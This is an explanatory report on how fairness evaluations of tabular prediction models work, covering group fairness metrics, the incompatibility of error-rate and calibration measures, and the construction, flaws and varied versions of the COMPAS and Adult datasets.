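# Fairness and bias evaluation on the COMPAS, Adult, law school and MIMIC datasets

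## How a fairness evaluation on tabular data works

A fairness evaluation measures how far a predictive model's results differ between groups of people, such as men and women or Black and white defendants. The models predict outcomes for individuals, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, a student will pass the bar exam, or a patient will die in intensive care. Researchers have studied such differences since the late 2000s, mostly on public datasets, and much of the work uses the same few. This report covers four of them. COMPAS holds records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and is named after a commercial tool that scored their risk of reoffending. Adult is an extract from a 1994 US census survey. The law school dataset describes students at 163 American law schools in 1991. MIMIC contains hospital records from intensive care.

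All four datasets are tables, with one row per case and one column per recorded fact. An evaluation reduces such a table to one or two numbers, such as a gap of 17 percentage points between men and women. This takes a series of decisions, most of them mundane, and any of them can change the result.

### From a table to a gap

The evaluator first chooses two columns of the table. One is the label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. The other is the sensitive attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex or age by which the evaluator will compare results. The remaining columns are features, the model's inputs. *Group Fairness Metrics*, a chapter of Hilde Weerts's open textbook, works through the procedure on an invented table of job applicants. The features include years of experience, a test score, an interview score and an average grade. The label records whether the company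 hired the person, and the sensitive attribute is gender, with three values.

Evaluators next preprocess the data, choosing rows, columns, codings and thresholds before training. They may drop rows with missing values. They turn a column of categories, such as occupation, into one yes-or-no column per category (one-hot encoding). They may also split a continuous quantity at a threshold to obtain a label. Adult's label, for example, is whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

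One of these choices is whether to include the sensitive attribute in the model's inputs. Weerts's hiring model includes it, but Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) left it out of every model they trained on the four datasets in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, which studies how well simple "explanation models" imitate a complex one for different groups. Leaving the column out does not remove the information, because other features can act as proxies, meaning that they can be used to predict the sensitive attribute. In all four datasets, Balagopalan and colleagues could identify the minority group from the remaining features better than chance.

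The evaluator then splits the rows at random into a training set and a test set. The evaluation uses only the test set, because a model can do well on the training rows by fitting patterns specific to them. Weerts splits the hiring table in half. Balagopalan and colleagues needed separate rows for training the explanation models and kept just 10% for testing, which leaves a COMPAS test set of about 615 people.

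A common choice of model is logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a learned weight, adds the results, and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. A threshold, usually 0.5, turns the score into a positive or negative prediction. Comparing predictions with labels gives the four counts in the confusion matrix: true positives (TP), false positives (FP), false negatives (FN) and true negatives (TN). A fairness evaluation uses one matrix per group instead of the single matrix of an ordinary evaluation, computes the same rate from each, and reports the difference.

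In the hiring example, the model selects 22.6% of men, 14.9% of women and 10.8% of non-binary applicants, so the widest gap is 12 percentage points. Among applicants in the same test set whom the company hired, the model fails to select 18.9% of men, 26.1% of women and 35.7% of non-binary people, so the widest gap is 17 points.

### The measures

Write Y for the label, Ŷ for the prediction and A for the sensitive attribute, with 1 for positive and 0 for negative. P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) then means the share of group a whose prediction is positive. Five quantities come out of each group's confusion matrix:

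- Base rate, the share of a group whose label is positive: P(Y = 1 | A = a), or (TP + FN) divided by the size of the group.
- Share predicted positive, also known as the selection rate: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a), or (TP + FP) divided by the size of the group.
- True positive rate: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a), or TP / (TP + FN).
- False positive rate: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a), or FP / (FP + TN).
- Positive predictive value, the share of positive predictions that prove correct: P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a), or TP / (TP + FP).

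The group measures are differences in rates between groups. The *demographic parity gap* is the difference in the share predicted positive, and the *equal opportunity gap* is the difference in the true positive rate. The *equalized odds difference* is the larger of the differences in the true positive rate and the false positive rate, which is how Fairlearn, a widely used Python fairness library, computes it.

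Calibration and AUROC are both measured on the score, before anyone applies a threshold. *Calibration* means that a given score has the same observed outcome rate in every group: P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) is the same for every group a, at each score r. If 70% of the men with a score of 0.7 turn out positive, 70% of the women with that score should too. The *AUROC* is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. It measures performance, and evaluators compare it between groups as they do accuracy.

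Each measure rests on an assumption about the data, which Fairlearn's guide *Common fairness metrics* explains. Demographic parity does not use the label. This makes sense if the recorded outcomes are thought to be distorted, or accurate but the product of injustice, and much less sense otherwise. Equalized odds assumes that the label is a good measurement of what the model should predict. Equal opportunity makes the same assumption but does not count false positives, so it suits cases where a false positive does little harm compared with a false negative. The choice of positive outcome therefore matters a good deal, because a positive prediction means a likely pass in the law school data and a likely arrest in COMPAS.

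Some papers report ratios instead of differences. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (Rahman, Pan and Foulds, 2025) writes all eight of its measures as ratios, with a benchmark of 0.8. That value comes from the "four-fifths rule" in US employment law, which treats a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Fairlearn's guide says the rule "has no validity" outside its original context. For differences, *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) treats values below 0.1 as broadly acceptable and describes that cut-off as a research convention. The two benchmarks can give different impressions of the same result. In Weerts's hiring example, the demographic parity difference of 0.12 is just above Narla's cut-off, while the ratio of 0.48 is far below 0.8.

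With more than two groups, the evaluator must also decide how to combine several comparisons into one number. Fairlearn subtracts the lowest rate from the highest. Balagopalan and colleagues, for some of their measures, average the difference over all pairs of groups. For the hiring model, the highest-minus-lowest rule gives a gap of 12 points and the pairwise average gives about 8, so the model exceeds the conventional limit of 0.1 under the first rule but not the second. Many studies avoid the question by merging people into two groups. *Where to Intervene?* (2026), a benchmark of fairness methods on privacy-protected synthetic data, gives the practical reason that most definitions and mitigation methods (procedures that change the data, the training or the predictions to reduce a disparity) exist for binary labels and binary groups.

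Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes the usual routine as picking a measure, computing it once on a test set and comparing it with a fixed threshold, and objects that this ignores chance variation, especially in small groups. The demonstration data in Fairlearn's guide illustrate the problem with eighteen invented people in three groups. The equalized odds difference is 1.0, the largest value possible, but it comes from only three people. One group has two people with negative labels, both predicted incorrectly, and another group has one, predicted correctly.

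### One model, two groups

Even without sampling noise, the measures can disagree because they compare different quantities. Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 people each, and 50% of group A and 30% of group B have a positive label. A model has a true positive rate of 70% and a positive predictive value of 70% in both groups. These figures determine the rest of each group's confusion matrix.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap (points) |
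|---|---|---|---|
| Positive labels (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 300 (30%) | 20 |
| True positives | 350 | 210 | |
| False negatives | 150 | 90 | |
| False positives | 150 | 90 | |
| True negatives | 350 | 610 | |
| Share predicted positive | 50% | 30% | 20 |
| True positive rate | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 12.9% | 17.1 |
| Positive predictive value | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 82% | 12 |

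The model has no equal opportunity gap, and its positive predictive value is the same for both groups, so an author who reports either metric alone can write that the model shows no disparity. For the same predictions, the demographic parity gap is 20 points, twice Narla's convention, and the ratio of selection rates is 0.6. The equalized odds difference is 17.1 points and comes entirely from false positives. The model wrongly flags 150 of the 500 people in group A whose label is negative, but only 90 of the 700 in group B.

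If the label is a new arrest, the last comparison is the one a defendant in group A would care about, because among people who are never arrested again, those in group A are more than twice as likely to be wrongly predicted to be arrested. If the label is passing the bar, the concern is for group B, whose members get a favourable prediction less often, although those who will pass get one exactly as often as those in group A who will pass. The positive predictive values are equal, but a negative prediction is wrong for 30% of the people in group A who receive one and 12.9% of those in group B, so a negative prediction does not mean the same thing in both groups.

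The 20-point demographic parity gap equals the gap in base rates, and a perfect model would have it too. To close it by raising group B to 50% predicted positive, the model must make 500 positive predictions in a group with only 300 positive labels, so at least 200 of them will be wrong. If the true positive rate stays at 70%, group B's positive predictive value falls from 70% to 42%, and its false positive rate rises to 41.4%, well above group A's. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) recounts proofs from 2016 and 2017 that unequal base rates make such conflicts between fairness measures unavoidable for any imperfect model.

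Base rates in real datasets differ on this scale. In the version of COMPAS that *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) uses, 52.3% of African-American defendants have a positive two-year recidivism label, against 39.1% of white defendants.

### The four datasets

The table below describes the versions of the four datasets that Balagopalan and colleagues used. They call the COMPAS data "recidivism". The feature counts are for the original columns, with the number after one-hot encoding in brackets.

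| Dataset | Rows | Features | Label | Sensitive attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | 9 (33) | Income above $50,000 | Sex (2 groups) |
| Law school | 20,427 | 8 (14) | Student passes the bar | Race (5 groups) |
| MIMIC | 21,139 | 49 (49) | Patient dies in intensive care | Sex (2 groups) |
| COMPAS (recidivism) | 6,150 | 6 (7) | Defendant reoffends | Race (2 groups) |

The same kind of model can produce very different disparities on the four datasets. With logistic regression, Balagopalan and colleagues measured a demographic parity gap of 25.9 points on the law school records, 22.1 on COMPAS, 17.5 on Adult and 1.4 on MIMIC. These figures are not a sound basis for ranking the datasets, because two of them compare racial groups, two compare the sexes, and the law school figure summarises five groups. The gap also depends on the model. When the researchers replaced logistic regression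 with a small neural network, the law school gap fell by about half, to 13.7 points, with the same students and the same label. On the other three datasets, the change of model moved the gap by less than two points.

Class imbalance, the difference between the numbers of positive and negative labels, also varies widely across the datasets. In the law school data 95% of students pass, while the COMPAS labels split 55 to 45. High accuracy is therefore easy to reach on the law school data and is weak evidence that a model predicts well.

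The table gives row counts for only one version of each dataset. Adult has 47,621 rows in *Where to Intervene?*, 45,222 in *FairlyUncertain* (2024), a benchmark of uncertainty in fairness methods, and 32,560 in *Bias Begins with Data* (2025), which presents a collection of fairness datasets named FairGround. FairGround includes three versions of COMPAS, with 4,743, 6,172 and 11,757 rows; the smallest covers only violent reoffending. Narla's law school table has 18,692 students, while *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models* (2026) has 20,800 and predicts a different label, their undergraduate grades. Two papers that report results on Adult or the law school data may therefore have evaluated different people, and sometimes predicted different outcomes.

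### Why researchers keep using them

*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest count of how often these datasets are used. It covers 558 articles on fairness from seven major conferences and a set of workshops between 2014 and June 2021. The articles used 226 datasets, more than 100 of which appeared only once. Adult appeared in 118 articles, COMPAS in 81 and Law School in 17. German Credit, a table of loan applicants from the 1970s, ranked third overall with 35. One version of MIMIC is among the 226 datasets, but not among the nine with ten or more uses. Later surveys of narrower fields show the same concentration. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024), which covers models that learn from data held in many separate places, found Adult in 33 of 48 works and described some of the standard datasets as overused. *A Systematic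 Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) counted 48 uses of Adult and 30 of COMPAS.

In their survey, Fabris and colleagues attribute the popularity of Adult, COMPAS and German Credit to their early use in founding papers of the field and a few very influential articles, including the news organisation ProPublica's 2016 investigation of the COMPAS tool. Researchers with a new method then had good reason to test it on data their readers already knew, which entrenched the datasets further. Fabris and colleagues also see merits in the datasets, which record the results of human processes, include sensitive attributes, and have base rates that differ between groups, so there is a disparity to find. Using them also signals to reviewers that nobody made up the data to suit the algorithm.

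Papers still use these datasets despite a good deal of criticism. *FairSplit* (October 2026), a method paper, uses Adult and COMPAS as its two tabular tests. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (November 2026) uses 36 datasets from FairGround, including Adult, Law School and three versions of COMPAS.

The main argument for shared benchmarks is that they make results comparable. A disparity of 5 points after mitigation is hard to interpret without knowing what earlier methods achieved on the same table. *FairlyUncertain*, for example, describes Folktables, a newer set of census tables, as an improved version of Adult and raises serious concerns about automating criminal justice, yet it keeps both Adult and COMPAS "for parity with prior work". This is a good reason, but it assumes that the earlier papers used the same rows, label and groups, and the row counts above suggest that they often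 did not. FairGround tries to fix this problem by distributing 44 datasets in prepared form.

Another reason is access. Data protection law and corporate caution make records with sensitive attributes hard to collect and harder to publish, so an outsider who wants to check a claim about fairness needs a table that is already public. For some claims, an old table is adequate. Elzayn and Goldin used COMPAS, Adult and two other datasets to confirm an equation that links accuracy to several fairness measures, and whether the equation holds does not depend on whether arrests should be predicted at all. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) supplements 120 prediction tasks built from newer census data with 12 from Adult, COMPAS, Law School and similar tables to check whether the results depend on the census source.

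The case for using these datasets weakens as the claims become broader. Fabris and colleagues advise scepticism towards any sweeping statement about the real world that rests on them, and Narla points out that most studies test a method on only one. Relying on shared data also narrows the questions that researchers ask. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, examined 280 experiments in 142 publications and compared the sensitive attributes in the data with those that anti-discrimination law protects. None of the 36 datasets recorded religion. Three recorded disability or health conditions, but no experiment used these attributes to compare groups.

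## COMPAS: arrest records used to predict recidivism

COMPAS is the name of both a commercial tool and a dataset. Northpointe, now Equivant, developed the tool, whose full name is Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Journalists at ProPublica compiled the dataset in 2016 to audit the tool. When fairness researchers refer to COMPAS, they nearly always mean the dataset. They typically train their own model to predict the arrests in it, so their results apply to that model and not to Northpointe's tool.

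### How ProPublica built the dataset

The survey used to produce COMPAS scores has more than 130 questions, as Barenstein notes in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), and some answers come from administrative records. Pretrial staff complete it with the defendant after arrest, usually within a day of jailing. The software returns scores from 1 to 10 for several risks, including recidivism, violence and failure to appear in court. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

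*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) describes how the journalists joined records from several offices to compare the scores with what defendants did afterwards. They obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014 through a public records request to the Broward County Sheriff's Office. They kept the 11,757 people scored before trial, because the county mainly uses the tool to decide on pretrial release. They then downloaded about 80,000 criminal records, up to 1 April 2016, from the county clerk's website, and added jail records from the sheriff and prison records from the state. They matched criminal records to scores by first name, last name and date of birth. Some of these details were entered incorrectly, and the journalists found an error rate of 3.75% in a random sample of 400 cases.

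To define the label, the journalists first matched each score to the case that had led to it, accepting any case with an arrest or charge date within 30 days of the assessment. They counted a person as a recidivist if a later crime led to a jail booking within two years. Traffic tickets, some municipal violations and arrests for missing a court hearing did not count. The two-year window comes from Northpointe's guide, which describes the score as a prediction of a new misdemeanour or felony within that time. The resulting table has 7,214 people. A smaller table of 6,172 people includes only those with details of the original case, and later papers use both.

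### What ProPublica and Northpointe each measured

ProPublica treated a medium or high score as a positive prediction and compared it with the label. The table below gives the results by race, with the shares predicted positive and the accuracies calculated from ProPublica's published counts.

| | Black defendants | White defendants | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 | |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% | 12.1 |
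| Share predicted positive | 58.8% | 34.8% | 24.0 |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% | 21.4 |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% | 19.7 |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% | 3.8 |
| Accuracy | 63.8% | 67.0% | 3.2 |

ProPublica based its case on error rates. The tool's mistakes tended to count against Black defendants and in favour of white ones. Among people with no new arrest, 45% of Black defendants had a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among people with a new arrest, 48% of white defendants had a low score, compared with 28% of Black defendants.

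Northpointe replied that the tool was fair by a different measure. Among defendants the tool rated medium or high, similar shares of each group, 63% and 59%, were arrested again. According to Barenstein, the company also complained that ProPublica had not reported accuracy by race, which is similar for the two groups. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that "both were right," which has become the usual verdict.

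The size of ProPublica's gap depends on the cutoff. Larson and colleagues report that when they counted only scores of 8 to 10 as positive, the false positive rate was 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. This stricter cutoff makes the tool look fairer if the gap is measured as a difference, which shrinks from 21 percentage points to 11, but less fair if it is measured as a ratio, which grows from about two to about three.

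### Why both could be right

Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that simple arithmetic connects the two findings. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The number with a positive label is Np, and the model correctly flags a share 1 − FNR of them, where FNR is the false negative rate (one minus the true positive rate). So TP = Np(1 − FNR). The positive predictive value (PPV) determines how many false positives come with each true positive, because FP/TP = (1 − PPV)/PPV. The false positive rate (FPR) is FP divided by the N(1 − p) people whose label is negative. Putting these together gives

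FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The first factor is the odds of a positive label, which the model's designer cannot change. If two groups have different odds but the same PPV, they cannot also have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate unless the predictions are perfect.

In the two-group example from the previous section, the base rates were 50% for group A and 30% for group B, and both groups had a PPV and a true positive rate of 70%. The identity gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.43 × 0.7, or 30%, for group A and 0.43 × 0.43 × 0.7, or 12.9%, for group B. On the same predictions for these 2,000 people, ProPublica's method would show a 17-point gap in false positive rates, and Northpointe's would show no gap in PPV.

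Changing the predictions does not help as long as the PPV stays at 70%. Even if the model identified every positive case in group B, the false positive rate there would reach only 18.4%, so the two groups' rates can be equal only if group A's falls. To match group B's current rate of 12.9%, the model would have to identify 30% of group A's positive cases instead of 70%. This would close the false positive gap but create a 40-point equal opportunity gap.

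By the identity, the difference in base rates explains only part of ProPublica's result. The false positive rate for Black defendants is 1.91 times that for white defendants. This ratio is the product of three factors: 1.63 from Black defendants' higher odds of a new arrest, 1.38 from their higher true positive rate, and 0.85 from their slightly higher PPV, which lowers the ratio. The difference in base rates makes some imbalance unavoidable, and Chouldechova concludes no more than that. The size of the imbalance and how it divides between false positives and false negatives also depend on the cutoff and on how each group's scores are spread around it.

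She started from calibration, which she calls test fairness, and found that COMPAS scores satisfy it well. She treats equal PPV above a cutoff as a consequence of calibration, but strictly, that holds only if the two groups' scores above the cutoff have the same distribution. In Broward County, white defendants' scores cluster towards the low end, while Black defendants' scores spread evenly from 1 to 10. This could explain the 4-point difference in PPV even if the scores are calibrated.

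These findings do not settle which fairness measure should matter. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives a heavier penalty to everyone rated high-risk. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference in average penalty between the groups is then the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a medium or high score meant 30 more days in jail, Black defendants with no later arrest would spend on average 6.4 days longer in jail than their white counterparts, even if the score were well calibrated. Longer criminal records do not fully explain the gap, since she found that it persisted among defendants charged only with a misdemeanour who had few prior offences. The same arithmetic limits mitigation methods. On COMPAS and three other tabular datasets, Elzayn and Goldin found that existing methods moved unfairness from one measure to another instead of improving them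 all.

### The missing cutoff

Both sides used a table that wrongly included some people. Checking whether someone had a new arrest within two years takes two years of records, and ProPublica's ended on 1 April 2016, so the two-year table should have excluded everyone scored after 1 April 2014. But ProPublica kept anyone who had either two years of observation or a new arrest within two years. A person scored in October 2014 was therefore included only if they had a new arrest.

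Barenstein, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission who did this work independently of the agency, found the error by plotting the assessment dates. The dates for people without a new arrest stop at 1 April 2014, as they should, but those for people with a new arrest continue to the end of December. All 998 late entries have a positive label, and removing them has the following effect:

| | ProPublica's table | Corrected table |
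|---|---|---|
| People | 7,214 | 6,216 |
| Positive labels | 3,251 | 2,253 |
| Base rate | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| False positive rate | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| False negative rate | 37.4% | 37.3% |
| Positive predictive value | 61.4% | 52.4% |
| Negative predictions that prove correct | 68.8% | 76.1% |

The false positive rate cannot change, because it is calculated only from people with a negative label and the correction removes none of them. The false negative rate is calculated only from people with a positive label. It could have changed, but it barely does because 62% of the late entries had medium or high scores, against 63% of the other recidivists. Predictive values depend on people with both labels. Among people with a medium or high score, the correction removes 623 who had a new arrest and none who did not, so the share with a new arrest falls. Chouldechova's identity also implies this,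 since PPV must fall if p falls while FPR and FNR stay the same.

ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds after the correction, because the false positive rates remain 45% and 23%. The correction slightly weakens Northpointe's defence. PPV drops from 63% to 55% for Black defendants and from 59% to 49% for white defendants, which widens the gap from about 4 points to about 6. Northpointe had worked from ProPublica's files and had not noticed the error either.

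The error has different consequences for researchers who train their own models. A logistic regression's average prediction on its training data equals the base rate, so a model trained on ProPublica's table will overstate the risk of a new arrest by about 9 percentage points on average. The error also makes the split of labels more even, at 55 to 45 instead of the corrected 64 to 36. The uncorrected data are still in use. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026), which tests a method for withholding uncertain predictions, follows ProPublica's screening, and its data include 2,809 recidivists among 6,172 people, or 45.5%.

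One way to avoid the problem is to model the time until a new arrest instead of using the two-year label. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) follows each defendant from first release until a new arrest, a return to custody for another reason, or the end of the records. The analysis can then include someone scored late in 2014 for the months that the records cover, whether or not an arrest followed. ProPublica used a similar method for part of its own analysis, but the two-year label became the benchmark.

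### Arrest as a substitute for offence

Even if the dates were correct, the label would still be based on arrests. A judge deciding whether to release someone wants to know whether that person will commit a crime, and many crimes lead to no arrest. If the chance of arrest differs between groups, that difference affects every measure that uses the label.

Some researchers have tried to avoid this problem by predicting only violent crime, arguing that police have little discretion over whether to make an arrest for it. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) tested that argument in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, using about 3.5 million incidents that police agencies in 16 states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or white. Police made an arrest in 56% of the incidents with a white offender and 42%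 of those with a Black offender. The difference was largest for robbery (36% against 19%) and aggravated assault (62% against 44%), and small for murder (73% against 67%) and rape (27% against 25%).

Black offenders were less likely to be arrested than white offenders, and much of the gap comes from where the offences took place. In Memphis, police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In Nashville, police made an arrest in 54%, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each city the two groups had similar arrest rates, but Memphis accounts for half of Tennessee's incidents with Black offenders and only 5% of those with white offenders. Comparing offenders within the same state cuts the average gap for simple assault from 13 percentage points to 6. Fogliato and colleagues could not confidently attribute the remaining gap to race or anything else,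 because the estimated effect of race changed in size and even sign depending on which incidents they analysed.

Such a gap could distort a fairness evaluation. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each contain 500 who will commit one violent offence, and police make an arrest for 56% of the offences in one group and 42% in the other. The label is positive for 280 people in the first group and 210 in the second, so the measured base rates differ by 7 percentage points although the true rates are equal. A model that predicts *offences* perfectly would flag 500 people in each group, but the offenders who were not arrested would count as false positives. Its measured false positive rate would be 31% in the first group and 37% in the second, and its PPV would be 56% and 42%. The model would look biased even though it is equally accurate for both groups, and a mitigation method that closed those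 gaps would make it worse at predicting offences.

It is unclear how far this applies to Broward County, because Florida is not among the 16 states and differences between distant cities matter less within one county. The general COMPAS label also covers drug offences, for which Fogliato and colleagues cite ample evidence that minorities face a *higher* risk of arrest. The two distortions could partly cancel or one could dominate, and ProPublica's table has no record of offences to check this against. The study by Fogliato and colleagues does undermine the assumption that restricting the label to violence makes it neutral.

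A more modest test is whether a model at least measures re-arrest better than it measures something it should not. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) applies this test to recidivism models, with being under 25 as the thing they should not measure. The paper accepts re-arrest as a stand-in for reoffending for this test, but stresses how qualified that acceptance is.

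### Errors in the other columns

Bao, Zhou and colleagues, in *It's COMPASlicated* (2021), argue that every part of such a table has errors, not just the label. Their team included criminal justice researchers as well as computer scientists, and some of their objections draw on knowledge of how courts work. US courts have accepted little besides the risk of flight or violent crime as grounds for holding someone before trial, and a label that counts any new misdemeanour measures neither. The two-year window also extends past the end of many cases, so it includes arrests made when the defendant was no longer awaiting trial.

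The features depend on the same police departments as the label. A count of prior arrests reflects how heavily police patrolled a neighbourhood as well as what the person did. One COMPAS survey question is whether there is much crime in the defendant's neighbourhood, and racial assumptions about what counts as crime can affect the answer. The race column comes from the sheriff's office and lists Hispanic as a race, though official practice is to record it as an ethnicity. Papers then merge the categories in different ways. Bao and colleagues cite a study of other criminal justice data, which found that officers recorded race inconsistently for everyone except people recorded as Black.

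The data also have a selection problem. Defendants can be rearrested only if they are free, and judges decide who is freed, partly by using the scores. If judges detain Black and white defendants at different rates, the defendants with usable outcomes are selected differently in each group. Correcting for this would require knowing who was released, but Fabris and colleagues point out that the dataset does not clearly indicate whether a defendant was detained or released before trial.

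Statistical corrections exist for most of these errors individually, but they require an estimate of the error's size, and crime has no true record from which to estimate it. Bao and colleagues therefore doubt that better methods can make the dataset suitable as a benchmark.

### Many datasets under one name

Researchers use many versions of COMPAS besides the three in FairGround. Balagopalan and colleagues used 6,150 rows, which matches the number of Black and white defendants among the 7,214 in ProPublica's data. *Where to Intervene?* also keeps only those two groups, but has 5,050 people after removing rows with missing values. *Unbiased Binning for Fairness-aware Attribute Representation* (2025) gives the size as about 6,800.

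*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) uses by far the largest version, with 60,789 observations, more than three for each of the 18,610 people whose scores ProPublica obtained. COMPAS gives each defendant at least three scores, so each row is probably a score rather than a person. If so, the same person appears several times and the score column mixes different kinds of risk. About 31% of the rows come from probation, a group ProPublica excluded.

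The order in which an analyst chooses columns and drops incomplete rows can greatly change how many people remain in the data. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) counted missing values in 6,395 rows of the two-year file, or 88.6%. Dropping incomplete rows first leaves about 800 people, while first choosing the half-dozen columns the model needs, as *Where to Intervene?* does, keeps most of the rows.

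Papers also differ in the label they use. Some predict any new arrest, some predict only a violent one, and others do not use arrests at all. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* splits the COMPAS score at 5 to create a binary label, and *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) uses the score itself as the outcome to examine whether race, sex or age affects it directly. Labels based on the score are the right choice for studying the tool, but a model trained on them learns to imitate Northpointe's software, and its accuracy does not measure how well anyone can predict crime.

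The choice of label changes the disparity before any model enters the picture. These base rates follow from the counts in Larson and colleagues and Barenstein:

| Label | Black defendants | White defendants | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years, as published | 51.4% | 39.4% | 12.1 |
| New arrest within two years, corrected | 42.8% | 30.2% | 12.6 |
| New arrest for a violent crime | 13.9% | 9.1% | 4.8 |
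| COMPAS score of 5 or more | 58.8% | 34.8% | 24.0 |

A perfect model reproduces the gap in base rates, so two perfect models tested on COMPAS could have demographic parity gaps of 5 and 24 points solely because they predict different outcomes. Versions of the violence label also differ. The base rate for all defendants is 11.4% in ProPublica's error tables, 16.2% in the sample for its regression and 17.3% in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on the limits of predicting rare violence.

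The COMPAS score can also be an input feature. *Where to Intervene?* includes the tool's low, medium or high rating among its inputs, and *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* uses the score together with age and prior offences. Any disparity in such a model comes partly from Northpointe's tool. When a benchmark averages over many datasets and includes three versions of COMPAS, as *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* does, defendants from one county enter the average three times.

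### Whether researchers should still use it

Bao and colleagues advise against using COMPAS, or any criminal justice dataset, as a generic real-world example for a new fairness method, because doing so can lead to errors and strip the data of its context. They describe papers that treat a high-risk prediction as the outcome a defendant would want because the dataset codes it as "positive", and others that treat being granted bail as good for people who cannot afford it. Readers may also take a result on COMPAS as a finding about criminal justice when the authors only wanted to show that an algorithm runs.

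Bao and colleagues blame publishing habits for much of this. Authors sometimes have less than a week to add an experiment in response to a review, so they tend to use whatever dataset they can download for free. Bao and colleagues ask reviewers to encourage well-designed simulations. In a simulation the true outcomes are known, so researchers can at least check whether a method that equalises error rates on a faulty label also equalises them on the real one. They still want researchers to work on criminal justice data, but with people who know the field.

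Papers that still use the dataset usually give one of a few reasons. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepts the criticisms but reports COMPAS results as a purely technical comparison, because the method it improves on was first shown on that data. *Differential Adjusted Parity for Learning Fair Representations* (2025) also cites the criticisms but uses the data as an ordinary test of its method, which is closer to what Bao and colleagues object to. Gottard, Verrina and Giordano (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Fairness-Adaptive Classification Trees*, call COMPAS and three other datasets ideal because ordinary algorithms show potential biases on them. But the COMPAS label can't show whether removing a disparity helped anyone, so the known disparity is not a useful test.

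*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* uses COMPAS for a better reason, which is that few other public datasets contain both a commercial tool's scores for individuals and what happened to those people afterwards. The dataset has no obvious substitute for studying how that tool performed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014, and Barenstein's correction takes one line of code. Most fairness papers don't study the tool and could use a different dataset.

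## Adult: census records used to predict income

Adult is the dataset that fairness papers use most often. Its label records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, based on incomes that people reported to trained census interviewers. This avoids the main weakness of COMPAS, which uses arrests as a proxy for offences. Adult's weakness is the $50,000 threshold, which is so high in the 1994 income distribution that it affects which groups a model appears to work well for and how much a mitigation method appears to reduce accuracy.

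### Where the records come from

Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker of the computer company Silicon Graphics released Adult in 1996 as data for testing machine learning algorithms in general. Fairness researchers adopted it later, partly because it records sex, race and age. In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Ding, Hardt and colleagues counted more than 300 fairness papers that used it. The earliest use they found in the field was in a 2009 paper by Calders and colleagues.

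The UCI Machine Learning Repository's download page, *Adult* (1996), describes the source only as the "1994 Census database". Becker extracted records from it for people over 16 who had an income above $100, worked at least some hours each week, and had a survey weight above 1. These filters left 48,842 people and removed most of those without paid work. Adult can therefore show inequality in pay but very little of the inequality in employment.

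Each person has 14 features. Six describe the person: age, sex, race, native country, marital status and relationship within the household (where the values "husband" and "wife" reveal sex). Two give education, as a named level and as a number. Another five are type of employer, occupation, weekly hours, capital gains and capital losses. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) explains that the last feature, fnlwgt, is the survey's final weight, the number of people in the US population that the row represents, though Fabris and colleagues call its precise meaning unclear. The weight's correlation with the label is −0.01, and the book advises against using it as a feature. According to the notes that Kohavi and Becker supplied with the data, the Census Bureau adjusts these weights to match population totals by race, age and sex. A model that uses the column may therefore learn a little about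 the sensitive attributes and gain almost nothing in accuracy.

About 7% of the rows have missing values, in columns such as occupation and type of employer. Kohavi and Becker count 45,222 complete rows, and report that 23.93% of all people and 24.78% of those with complete rows earn more than $50,000. Only about 13% of the 3,620 people with incomplete rows therefore earn that much, so dropping these rows removes a group that is poorer than average. Some analysts may keep all the incomplete rows without noticing, because the files mark a missing value with a question mark, which the common Python library pandas treats as one more category unless the user specifies otherwise.

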